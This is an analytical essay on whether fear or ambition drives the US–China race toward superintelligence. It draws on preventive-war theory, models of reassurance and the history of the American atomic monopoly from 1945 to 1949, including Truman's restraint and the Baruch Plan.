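At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, according to Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Xi also announced the creation of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which the state news agency Xinhua called "a public good" in *Riding the wave of innovation* (Guangming Online, 2026). Among commentaries in state media, China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) urged leading nations to turn competition into cooperation, and Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asked whether they could stop their rivalry from hardening into "domination or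 permanent confrontation".

Such statements reveal little about private aims, because a country that is behind has good reason to speak against racing whatever it would do if it were ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the cooperative language is a tactic. They argue that China favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat, which would help it catch up while others slow down. They base this on China's record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. This history is a reason to want strict verification, but it is weak evidence about what China would do with a lead. They also call China's aims "revisionist", meaning that it wants to change the present world order, but a state can want that without wanting the new order to be permanent.

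A warning published in mid-November 2026 is more revealing because it appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong essay (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

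The *Qiushi* warning is evidence for both sides. Officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason to avoid a race. But the warning concerned the same rapid self-improvement that leads Aschenbrenner and Amodei to expect a decisive lead, so the idea has now reached the party's leading publications. Chinese companies are discussing it too. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

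Days after the warning appeared, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting added little detail. Such an agreement would limit one dangerous use of AI, but either government could comply with it and still try to build the most powerful system first.

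### Kahl's contest without a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, questions whether the AI race has a single prize. His Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) divides the competition into several parts: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over whose technology and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

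According to Kahl, American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, and Chinese companies around 10%. American companies also had the best models, but the best Chinese models were already almost as good at everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code. Kahl thought China could gain ground by spreading cheaper models around the world and applying AI to machines. He therefore considered an "asymmetric" bipolarity the most plausible outcome, with each country leading in different areas and neither winning outright.

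If he is right, no single breakthrough would give a government control over its rivals, and staking everything on reaching one first would make little sense. The weak point is his assumption that the areas will stay separate. An AI system that could do the work of the best engineers might design better chips, robots and weapons, turning a lead in models into a lead in the other areas. The small gap that Kahl saw in everyday office tasks is weak evidence either way.

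However, even good designs have to be built. Chan told the House committee that the Chinese company Unitree had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that American companies with better robot software might struggle to match Chinese production. An American lead in AI models might then take years to become a military advantage, which would give China time to catch up.

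## The case that fear of a rival's advantage is the stronger motive

Even if the sceptics are right that neither the United States nor China wants to rule the other, neither government can be sure of its rival's intentions. If AI might give one of them a lead that the other could never undo, each has a reason to act first, though both would be content with things as they are.

### Why a promise is not enough

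War destroys people and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to make such a deal. One reason is that each side has secrets about its strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about them. Another is that a government may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its word, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

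The problem is worst when one state is about to become much stronger than another. As the blog Political Violence at a Glance explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would rather avoid war by having the rising state promise not to exploit its strength later, but both know that this promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. No court or police force can hold a dominant state to its word, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. The rival may therefore decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

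Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Conmitment Problem*, showed that large and rapid shifts in power can cause war even when governments know everything about each other. He thought explanations based on ignorance gave an odd account of 1939. Britain became readier to fight because it had grown more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

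In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger in the AI race is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Openness would prevent some mistakes, but on Powell's account a government that learned its rival was about to become overwhelmingly powerful might be more willing to attack.

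Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out a gap in the theory. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state never wants war, because it gains by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War, and they fought anyway.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two equally strong states share stakes worth 1 a year, such as trade, territory and influence. They look 20 years ahead and value the last year as much as the first. In peace each gets 0.5 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all the stakes, but the war destroys 30% of their value. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35 a year, from war. Neither wants to fight, since 20 years of peace are worth 10 to each state and war is worth only 7.

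Suppose one state is about to build powerful AI, which will let it leave its rival with only 0.10 a year. The rival's choice depends on how long it expects that advantage to last.

| What happens to the rival | Calculation | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 20 × 0.35 | 7.0 |
| Permanent domination | 20 × 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Domination for 4 years, then equality | 4 × 0.10 + 16 × 0.50 | 8.4 |

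The rival prefers war if it expects permanent domination, but peace if it expects to recover after four years. The leader's weapons and intentions are the same in both cases, so the rival fights because it believes the domination will be permanent. With these numbers, war becomes the better choice once the rival expects more than seven and a half years of domination.

The leader can't easily offer its rival enough to prevent a war. Even if it handed over all the stakes for a year before its AI was ready, the rival would get 1.0 and then 19 years at 0.10, or 2.9 in total, which is less than it could expect from fighting immediately. A slower shift would make a deal easier. If the rival's prospects in a war worsened by only 0.025 a year, it could wait a year and still expect 19 × 0.325, or about 6.2, from fighting. Waiting would reduce what it could expect from a war by about 0.8, which the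 leader could make up from that year's stakes, and the two could make a similar deal the next year. People who expect AI to advance abruptly therefore have more reason to fear a preventive war than people who expect steady progress.

The figure of 0.35 is a high estimate for a war between nuclear powers. If war would leave the rival with 0.10 a year or less, the rival would gain nothing by fighting, even to escape permanent domination. Fearon himself argues in a chapter of the RAND collection that AI would not overturn nuclear deterrence.

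A state could also try to make losing the race less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it down. In the example, a state that could still secure 0.35 a year if it came second would have no reason to start a war.

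### The trap in racing

Advocates of racing say that the first state with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that governments will realise this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they make racing extremely dangerous. If American superintelligence could disarm China, China has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The paper relies on defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want to survive and stay secure, rather than on Mearsheimer's theory that they grab power whenever they can.

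Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. If China didn't notice how important superintelligence is, the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. Secrecy would be difficult because data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. China would expect to win only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and an attack becomes more tempting if it can't.

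Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might launch a limited attack, using hacking or conventional missiles, and bet that the United States would not escalate. Their argument therefore does not require China to welcome a nuclear war. But the bet could go badly wrong, which is a reason for China not to make it.

Some researchers think a race would be dangerous even without a war. An AI could outpace every rival only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If its operators did keep control, they could use it to overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

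Fear can make a government accept these risks knowingly. In one of the paper's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, they will go ahead, even though they have no wish to dominate anyone.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their illustrative scores give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the argument requires that it get 2 and the other 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They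 conclude that an agreement could work even if inspectors didn't catch every violation.

That conclusion depends heavily on scoring a lost race at 0, only slightly worse than the 1 given to racing, even though the paper assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. If losing scored −50 and the other scores stayed the same, a state would need to be about 86% confident before holding back. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that a race might kill everyone and should score much less than 1, which would lower the confidence required. But a state terrified of coming second will still need a lot of reassurance before it stops racing.

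### Sabotage as an alternative to war

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also think that states compete mainly to protect themselves, and they expect fear to produce a standoff. If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would try to sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

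The sabotage could begin quietly. Spies could learn where the project is vulnerable, and insiders or hackers could spoil the training of a model. If that failed, a government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that moving the computers underground would not help much, because construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. They think the United States and China are already in this position, and that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China instead of making it give in.

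If sabotage worked, it would ease the commitment problem. A frightened government could slow its rival's rise without a full-scale war, and a slower rise leaves more room for deals. The government might also use the delay to get ahead, which would give its rival the same fear.

Michael Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. His first objection applies more to bombing than to hacking, since a saboteur might need to spoil only one important training run. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, because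 a government will not be deterred by an attack it mistakes for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs are unpredictable enough for a cyberattack to be mistaken in this way.

### What leaders would have to believe

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, argues that stability depends less on how fast AI is advancing than on leaders' beliefs and expectations about it. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out. Mueller compares the despair Chinese leaders might feel if they were about to lose the race with the desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941.

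Mueller does not think this makes war likely. For a war to start, deterrence also has to fail, and it usually works between great powers because the harm a war would do is so obvious. Chinese leaders might also be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should be less effective over AI "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous". That is a large exception, because the argument from fear is that leaders may come to believe this.

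Other RAND researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, identifies the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues described six ways AI could cause a major war, but judged that it probably would not. Patell and Guest place this article at the low end of the range of estimates and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

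Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, summarizes RAND's view as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark worries that officials who understand what AI might do could become readier to attack, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy to him. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he admits that companies have strong incentives to do so because it attracts investment. Anthropic's warnings about a runaway advantage could frighten a foreign government whether or not they are right.

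IAPS argues that China's beliefs about American AI progress would probably stay fairly accurate, because American companies cannot keep their progress secret from Chinese spies. Chinese policy advisers' doubts about current AI methods make an attack less likely for now. But those doubts could also mean that Chinese leaders become afraid suddenly and late, with little time left to negotiate.

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Until then, politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, Americans debated preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more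 likely, since the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of conflict.

Fear can still be a strong motive despite these doubts about war. A government that is too cautious to bomb its rival may still spy on it, sabotage it, cut off its supplies or race to build the same technology. Fear explains such behaviour with fewer assumptions than ambition does, because a government can want to avoid being dominated without believing that it could dominate anyone.

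### How a leader might show restraint

If fear is the problem, a leading state could try to reduce it. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using AI to destroy a rival's independence, and they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not do this even if it had the power. The aim would be to protect the United States, since a rival that feels safe has less reason to attack. They claim only that this approach deserves to be weighed against other ways of preventing a war, not that it is the best one.

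Private assurances are weak evidence of peaceful intent because they cost nothing, so an aggressive government would offer them too. Patell and Guest show that spending a lot of money on a peaceful gesture is also unconvincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would cost the United States 10. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 10 for a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 from trampling. Any gesture too expensive for the aggressive government would therefore be too expensive for the restrained one as well. Patell and Guest call this kind of expense a sunk cost, and find the same problem with costs that a government pays in instalments whatever it does.

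A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful. With the same numbers, a penalty of 100 would be enough to restrain even an aggressive government. The United States could make public pledges, or Congress could pass a law giving itself a say before any first strike. But American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary if doing so benefited the country, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

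Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that matters today may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This would be a real loss, but it is hard to know how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a dominant United States might be able to take them back by force.

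Another difficulty is the type shift problem, which is that a restrained government may later become aggressive. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 10 units of harm and trampling would do it 100. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival will then hold back only if it thinks the chance of such a change is 10% or less. That is a demanding limit for a promise that may have to survive several presidents. The result also assumes, though this is not explicit in their formal model, that the later government would want dominance more than anyone had allowed for. Otherwise, a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop one that became aggressive later.

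Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or nearly so. The United States might build AI that refuses to help with it, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A rival that could confirm these limits would no longer have to trust American intentions. But developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse such requests reliably, and the rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without the limits. Even an AI that obeyed the limits might invent something with both peaceful and military uses, or help build a successor that did not obey them. Locking rules into every future system would be risky, because people might later need to correct a mistake.

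Reassuring the rival is much easier if it is uncertain. In the 20-year example, suppose the rival expects either permanent domination or continued equality. It will prefer peace as long as it thinks the chance of domination is below 37.5%. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it must therefore believe that the chance of the United States using that advantage is below 37.5%. If it sees only an even chance that the United States will gain the advantage, that limit rises to 75%. Modest measures such as regular talks, pledges and stronger oversight by Congress might then be enough to prevent an attack, though they would never satisfy a rival that was certain it would be dominated.

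Patell and Guest add that restraint need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. The United States could leave its chips abroad for a fixed number of years after it reached a given level of AI, which would give other countries time to restore the balance. Efforts to prolong the American lead undermine this reassurance, since they give a rival reason to think it will never catch up.

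## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The sceptics' best example of a state that held back despite a technological lead is the United States, which did not go to war during its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But American leaders may have held back because they lacked the means to dominate, because they did not want to dominate, or because they hoped to keep the monopoly without going to war. Some evidence supports each explanation.

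### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The American arsenal was much smaller than many US war planners thought. The political scientist Paul Avey gives the totals in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*.

| Year | Atomic bombs | Total force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

From 1946 to mid-1948, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry these bombs. All were B-29s based at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from airfields abroad. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the assembly teams together could prepare only two a day. At that rate, preparing all 50 bombs would have taken 25 days.

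General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force responsible for atomic attacks, in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack. According to Avey, no crew hit the target. Across 303 bombing runs, crews typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

In a real war, American bomber crews might not have found their targets. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes target folders full of old and often inaccurate information. The air force tried to improve them by interviewing former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Air force leaders also quietly accepted that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions because they would not have enough fuel to return.

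War planners expected far more of this force than it could do, partly because secrecy rules kept them from knowing the size of the stockpile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine. Trojan, a plan from early 1949, called for 133 bombs on 70 industrial centres, including eight on Moscow. The stockpile reached that size only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

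Even a successful attack might not have won the war. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would do little to break the public's will, and might even unite people behind their government (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The Soviet Union had survived the German invasion of 1941, which Avey considers at least as destructive as anything American bombers could have done before 1949.

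Meanwhile the Red Army could have taken Western Europe. British planners estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American officials thought it could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months, and some analysts thought two. Avey accepts that some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but still concludes that the West could not have defended Europe. American planners expected to retreat, drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union from bases in Britain and the Middle East, and then build an army to retake the continent, much as the Allies had done in the Second World War.

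So the United States had too few forces to conquer the Soviet Union quickly, but this was partly by choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 budget year, and President Harry Truman would allow no more than about $15 billion. According to Battle, Truman feared that the appearance of rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a chapter on American policy at the start of the nuclear era, puts the American economy at three times the size of the Soviet one when the war ended. A government that wanted to dominate the world could have kept more of its army, trained more bomber crews and spent more on bombs. The shortage of forces is therefore also weak evidence that the United States was not trying to dominate.

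### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, who became a consultant to the RAND Corporation in 1948, thought that a Soviet nuclear arsenal would make war inevitable and that the United States should strike before the Soviet Union built one. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic energy. The threat might have worked without a war, but only if Soviet leaders had believed it.

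Gentile found similar ideas among military officers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie wrote a secret memorandum strongly recommending a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, wrote that such a war "would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war".

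The idea of striking first reached President Truman. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, recommended that the United States rethink what counted as aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this, and marked the relevant paragraphs for him when they forwarded the report. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, attached a letter about a possible law that would require the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Truman did not adopt the proposal.

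Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but much of it was closer to pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. LeMay told his commanders that he didn't mean they should "go out and attack Russia tomorrow", only that they need not wait for the Soviets to strike first. That position is compatible with letting a peaceful rival build as many bombs as it likes. Fewer people seem to have supported preventive war in the strict sense. Those who did, such as von Neumann and Ofstie, argued mainly from fear of a future Soviet attack and hardly ever from a wish to rule.

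Two of the most prominent public calls for war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

### Why Truman refused

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman was horrified by the bomb. According to the review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), Wellerstein believes Truman made few real decisions about the attacks on Japan. Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military base, and the bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and gave the horror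 of killing so many people as his reason.

For the rest of the monopoly, Truman kept the bombs out of military hands. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, another review of the book, stresses Wellerstein's claim that Truman took personal control of atomic weapons to make sure that nobody used them again. Lauder finds the argument persuasive partly because Wellerstein relies on documents from the time, whereas later memoirs often made muddled decisions look planned. The best-known statement of Truman's opposition, that war prevents nothing "except peace", comes from his memoirs, so the same caution applies to it.

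Truman was unwilling to start a war, but he was willing to use the bomb in one that someone else had started. In September 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he approved NSC 30, a policy requiring the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. Forrestal recorded that Truman prayed he would never again have to decide to use the bomb, but said he would do so if necessary.

The government explained its refusal most fully in the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret strategy review written after the first Soviet test. It listed war as one of four possible policies but recommended a rapid military build-up instead, aiming to change the world "by means short of war". It argued against a surprise attack because atomic bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still seize most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would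 also find such an attack repugnant and doubt that the war was just.

It is hard to tell whether the moral or the military objection mattered more, because until at least 1948 the military one was sufficient by itself. A war would have begun with 13 bombs and the loss of Europe. Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing after Nagasaki is better evidence of revulsion, since Japan could not strike back with atomic weapons. But he also had another reason to stop, because Japan had just offered to surrender on one condition.

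Another sign of moral restraint is that the United States did not even make a serious threat. The National Security Council wrote in 1950 that the country "is not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. A threat is a much smaller commitment than a war, so doubts about winning do not fully explain why the government would not threaten Moscow. But it could have feared that Stalin would call its bluff.

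Anderson, Kenney and the Bikini board, who all supported preventive war, tried to redefine aggression so that striking first would count as defence. They would have had little reason to do this if Americans had been comfortable with attacking first. The two researchers interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* also attribute American restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints, according to a summary of the interview. The most defensible conclusion is that Truman would probably have refused a preventive war on moral grounds, but that nobody gave him a plan good enough to test this.

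### How the United States tried to keep its lead

Although it rejected war, the American government took several other steps to preserve its monopoly. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had told the secretary of war in April 1945 that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). The reason he gave for a lasting lead was security, and nothing in his remark suggests a wish to govern other countries.

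Groves first used the Combined Development Trust to gain control of 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this significantly hampered the Soviet programme. But uranium had had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it. When governments did search, they found it was fairly plentiful, and the Soviet Union prospected for its own across Central Asia.

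Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act put the American programme under a civilian commission and forbade officials to share information about making atomic weapons with any foreign country. This cut off even Britain, which had started its own bomb project before the United States and had then transferred its experts to the American one. Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1944 that their cooperation would continue after the war, but few members of Congress knew about the promise. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

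The McMahon Act shows that the United States was willing to withhold the bomb from a close ally, but not that Congress wanted to keep Britain weak. News of a Soviet spy ring had broken a few months earlier, and a ban on sharing with any country was the simplest protection against leaks.

The most ambitious proposal was to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this plan changed in the spring of 1946. A group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every facility that could contribute to a weapon. It would spread these facilities among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.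 The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Truman's representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Punishment would be immediate and might include atomic attack. Private companies would keep more of the industry. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until much later.

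The order of these steps explains much of the Soviet Union's suspicion. It would begin by revealing its uranium deposits, and perhaps much about its industry, which were details American bomber crews lacked. It would also have to give up its bomb programme. If the United States then lost interest, it could stop the process and keep its arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Even if every stage went ahead, American scientists would still know how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists might not. Soviet officials could easily see the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent with the approval of the United Nations.

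The Soviet counter-proposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented a few days later, reversed the order by putting disarmament first. All states would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have disarmed before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was complying, while the Red Army stayed in Eastern Europe. Each government's plan required the other to make the dangerous concession first, so both faced Fearon's commitment problem.

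In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several reasons, and that by mid-1946 both governments were continuing them mainly for propaganda.

On paper, the Baruch Plan would have ended the American monopoly, and Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise how unusual it was for influential people in a leading state to consider giving up such a weapon. But a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper from early 1946 suggests a more calculating motive. The Joint Chiefs expected American pre-eminence to "wane with the passage of time" and wanted international controls in place before other countries had the bomb. Until those controls existed, they wanted to withhold technical know-how and information about raw materials. This is close to Ikenberry's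 account of a winner that uses its strongest moment to shape the rules it will live under later. The plan would have given the United States a durable advantage while leaving it without its most powerful weapon.

These efforts show that the government wanted to keep its lead and was willing to buy minerals, keep secrets and bargain hard to do so, but was not willing to go to war.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

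How urgently a government acts to protect its lead depends on how long it expects the lead to last. Most American experts expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did.

| Who made the forecast | When | When they expected a rival to have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant | September 1944 | Possibly within four years |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
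| Physicist Leo Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early 1946 | 1951 to 1953 with foreign help, 1961 to 1966 without |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

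The Soviet test came in August 1949, earlier than all but the first of these forecasts had predicted. Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that the United States controlled the known uranium, and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and industry were the main obstacles, but he did not expect Stalin to force a ruined economy to concentrate on the bomb, whatever civilians suffered, or to take factories from Eastern and Central Europe. Soviet spies had also obtained important details of the American design. Groves knew more about this spying than most of the forecasters did, but he seems to have ignored it.

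The forecasts were also vague. Some people meant the time until the Soviet Union understood how to build a bomb, while others meant the time until it had tested one or built a useful stockpile. Many settled on five years, and Gordin notes that they gave the same figure in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

If the Soviet bomb always seems five years away, a president is under little pressure to act and can wait for a better war plan, a larger stockpile or a change in Soviet policy. If American officials had known in the summer of 1947 that their monopoly would last only two more years, supporters of preventive war would have had a stronger argument, though the United States had only 13 bombs at the time. Forecasts of a long monopoly also made secrecy look more effective than it was. Bush and Conant, who expected rivals to catch up quickly, wanted to share scientific information and begin international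 inspections.

The Soviet test shocked nearly everyone. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson preferred for a while to believe it was a laboratory accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The test led to NSC-68 and spurred the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb.

It also created another opportunity to strike, less discussed than the monopoly. The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* tentatively forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 bombs in 1953 and 200 by the end of 1955. It added that 200 bombs on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. American leaders now had a reason to strike before then, a much larger arsenal than in 1947, and a rival with only a few bombs. They still chose a build-up over an attack. This is better evidence that they were unwilling to strike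 than anything from 1946, although the Red Army could still have overrun Europe.

### What the monopoly achieved

The bomb was a disappointing tool for extracting concessions. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov took a hard line at that meeting to show that the Soviet Union would not be intimidated. Within three months Byrnes had concluded that the bomb was not helping him negotiate, and he adopted a plan for international control.

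The monopoly probably did more to discourage the Soviet Union from using force. Stalin said in public that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but in private he told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and ordered a crash programme to restore it. Gromyko later recalled that Soviet generals worried about what the United States could do to their cities with just 10 or 15 bombs. In the years after the war, Stalin backed down over his claims to a role in occupying Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey.

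Berlin was the hardest test of the American atomic monopoly. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, but American, British and French forces occupied its western half. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals that connected that half to the West, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade. Stalin considered a strong Germany allied with the United States so dangerous that he was willing to confront the only country with the bomb.

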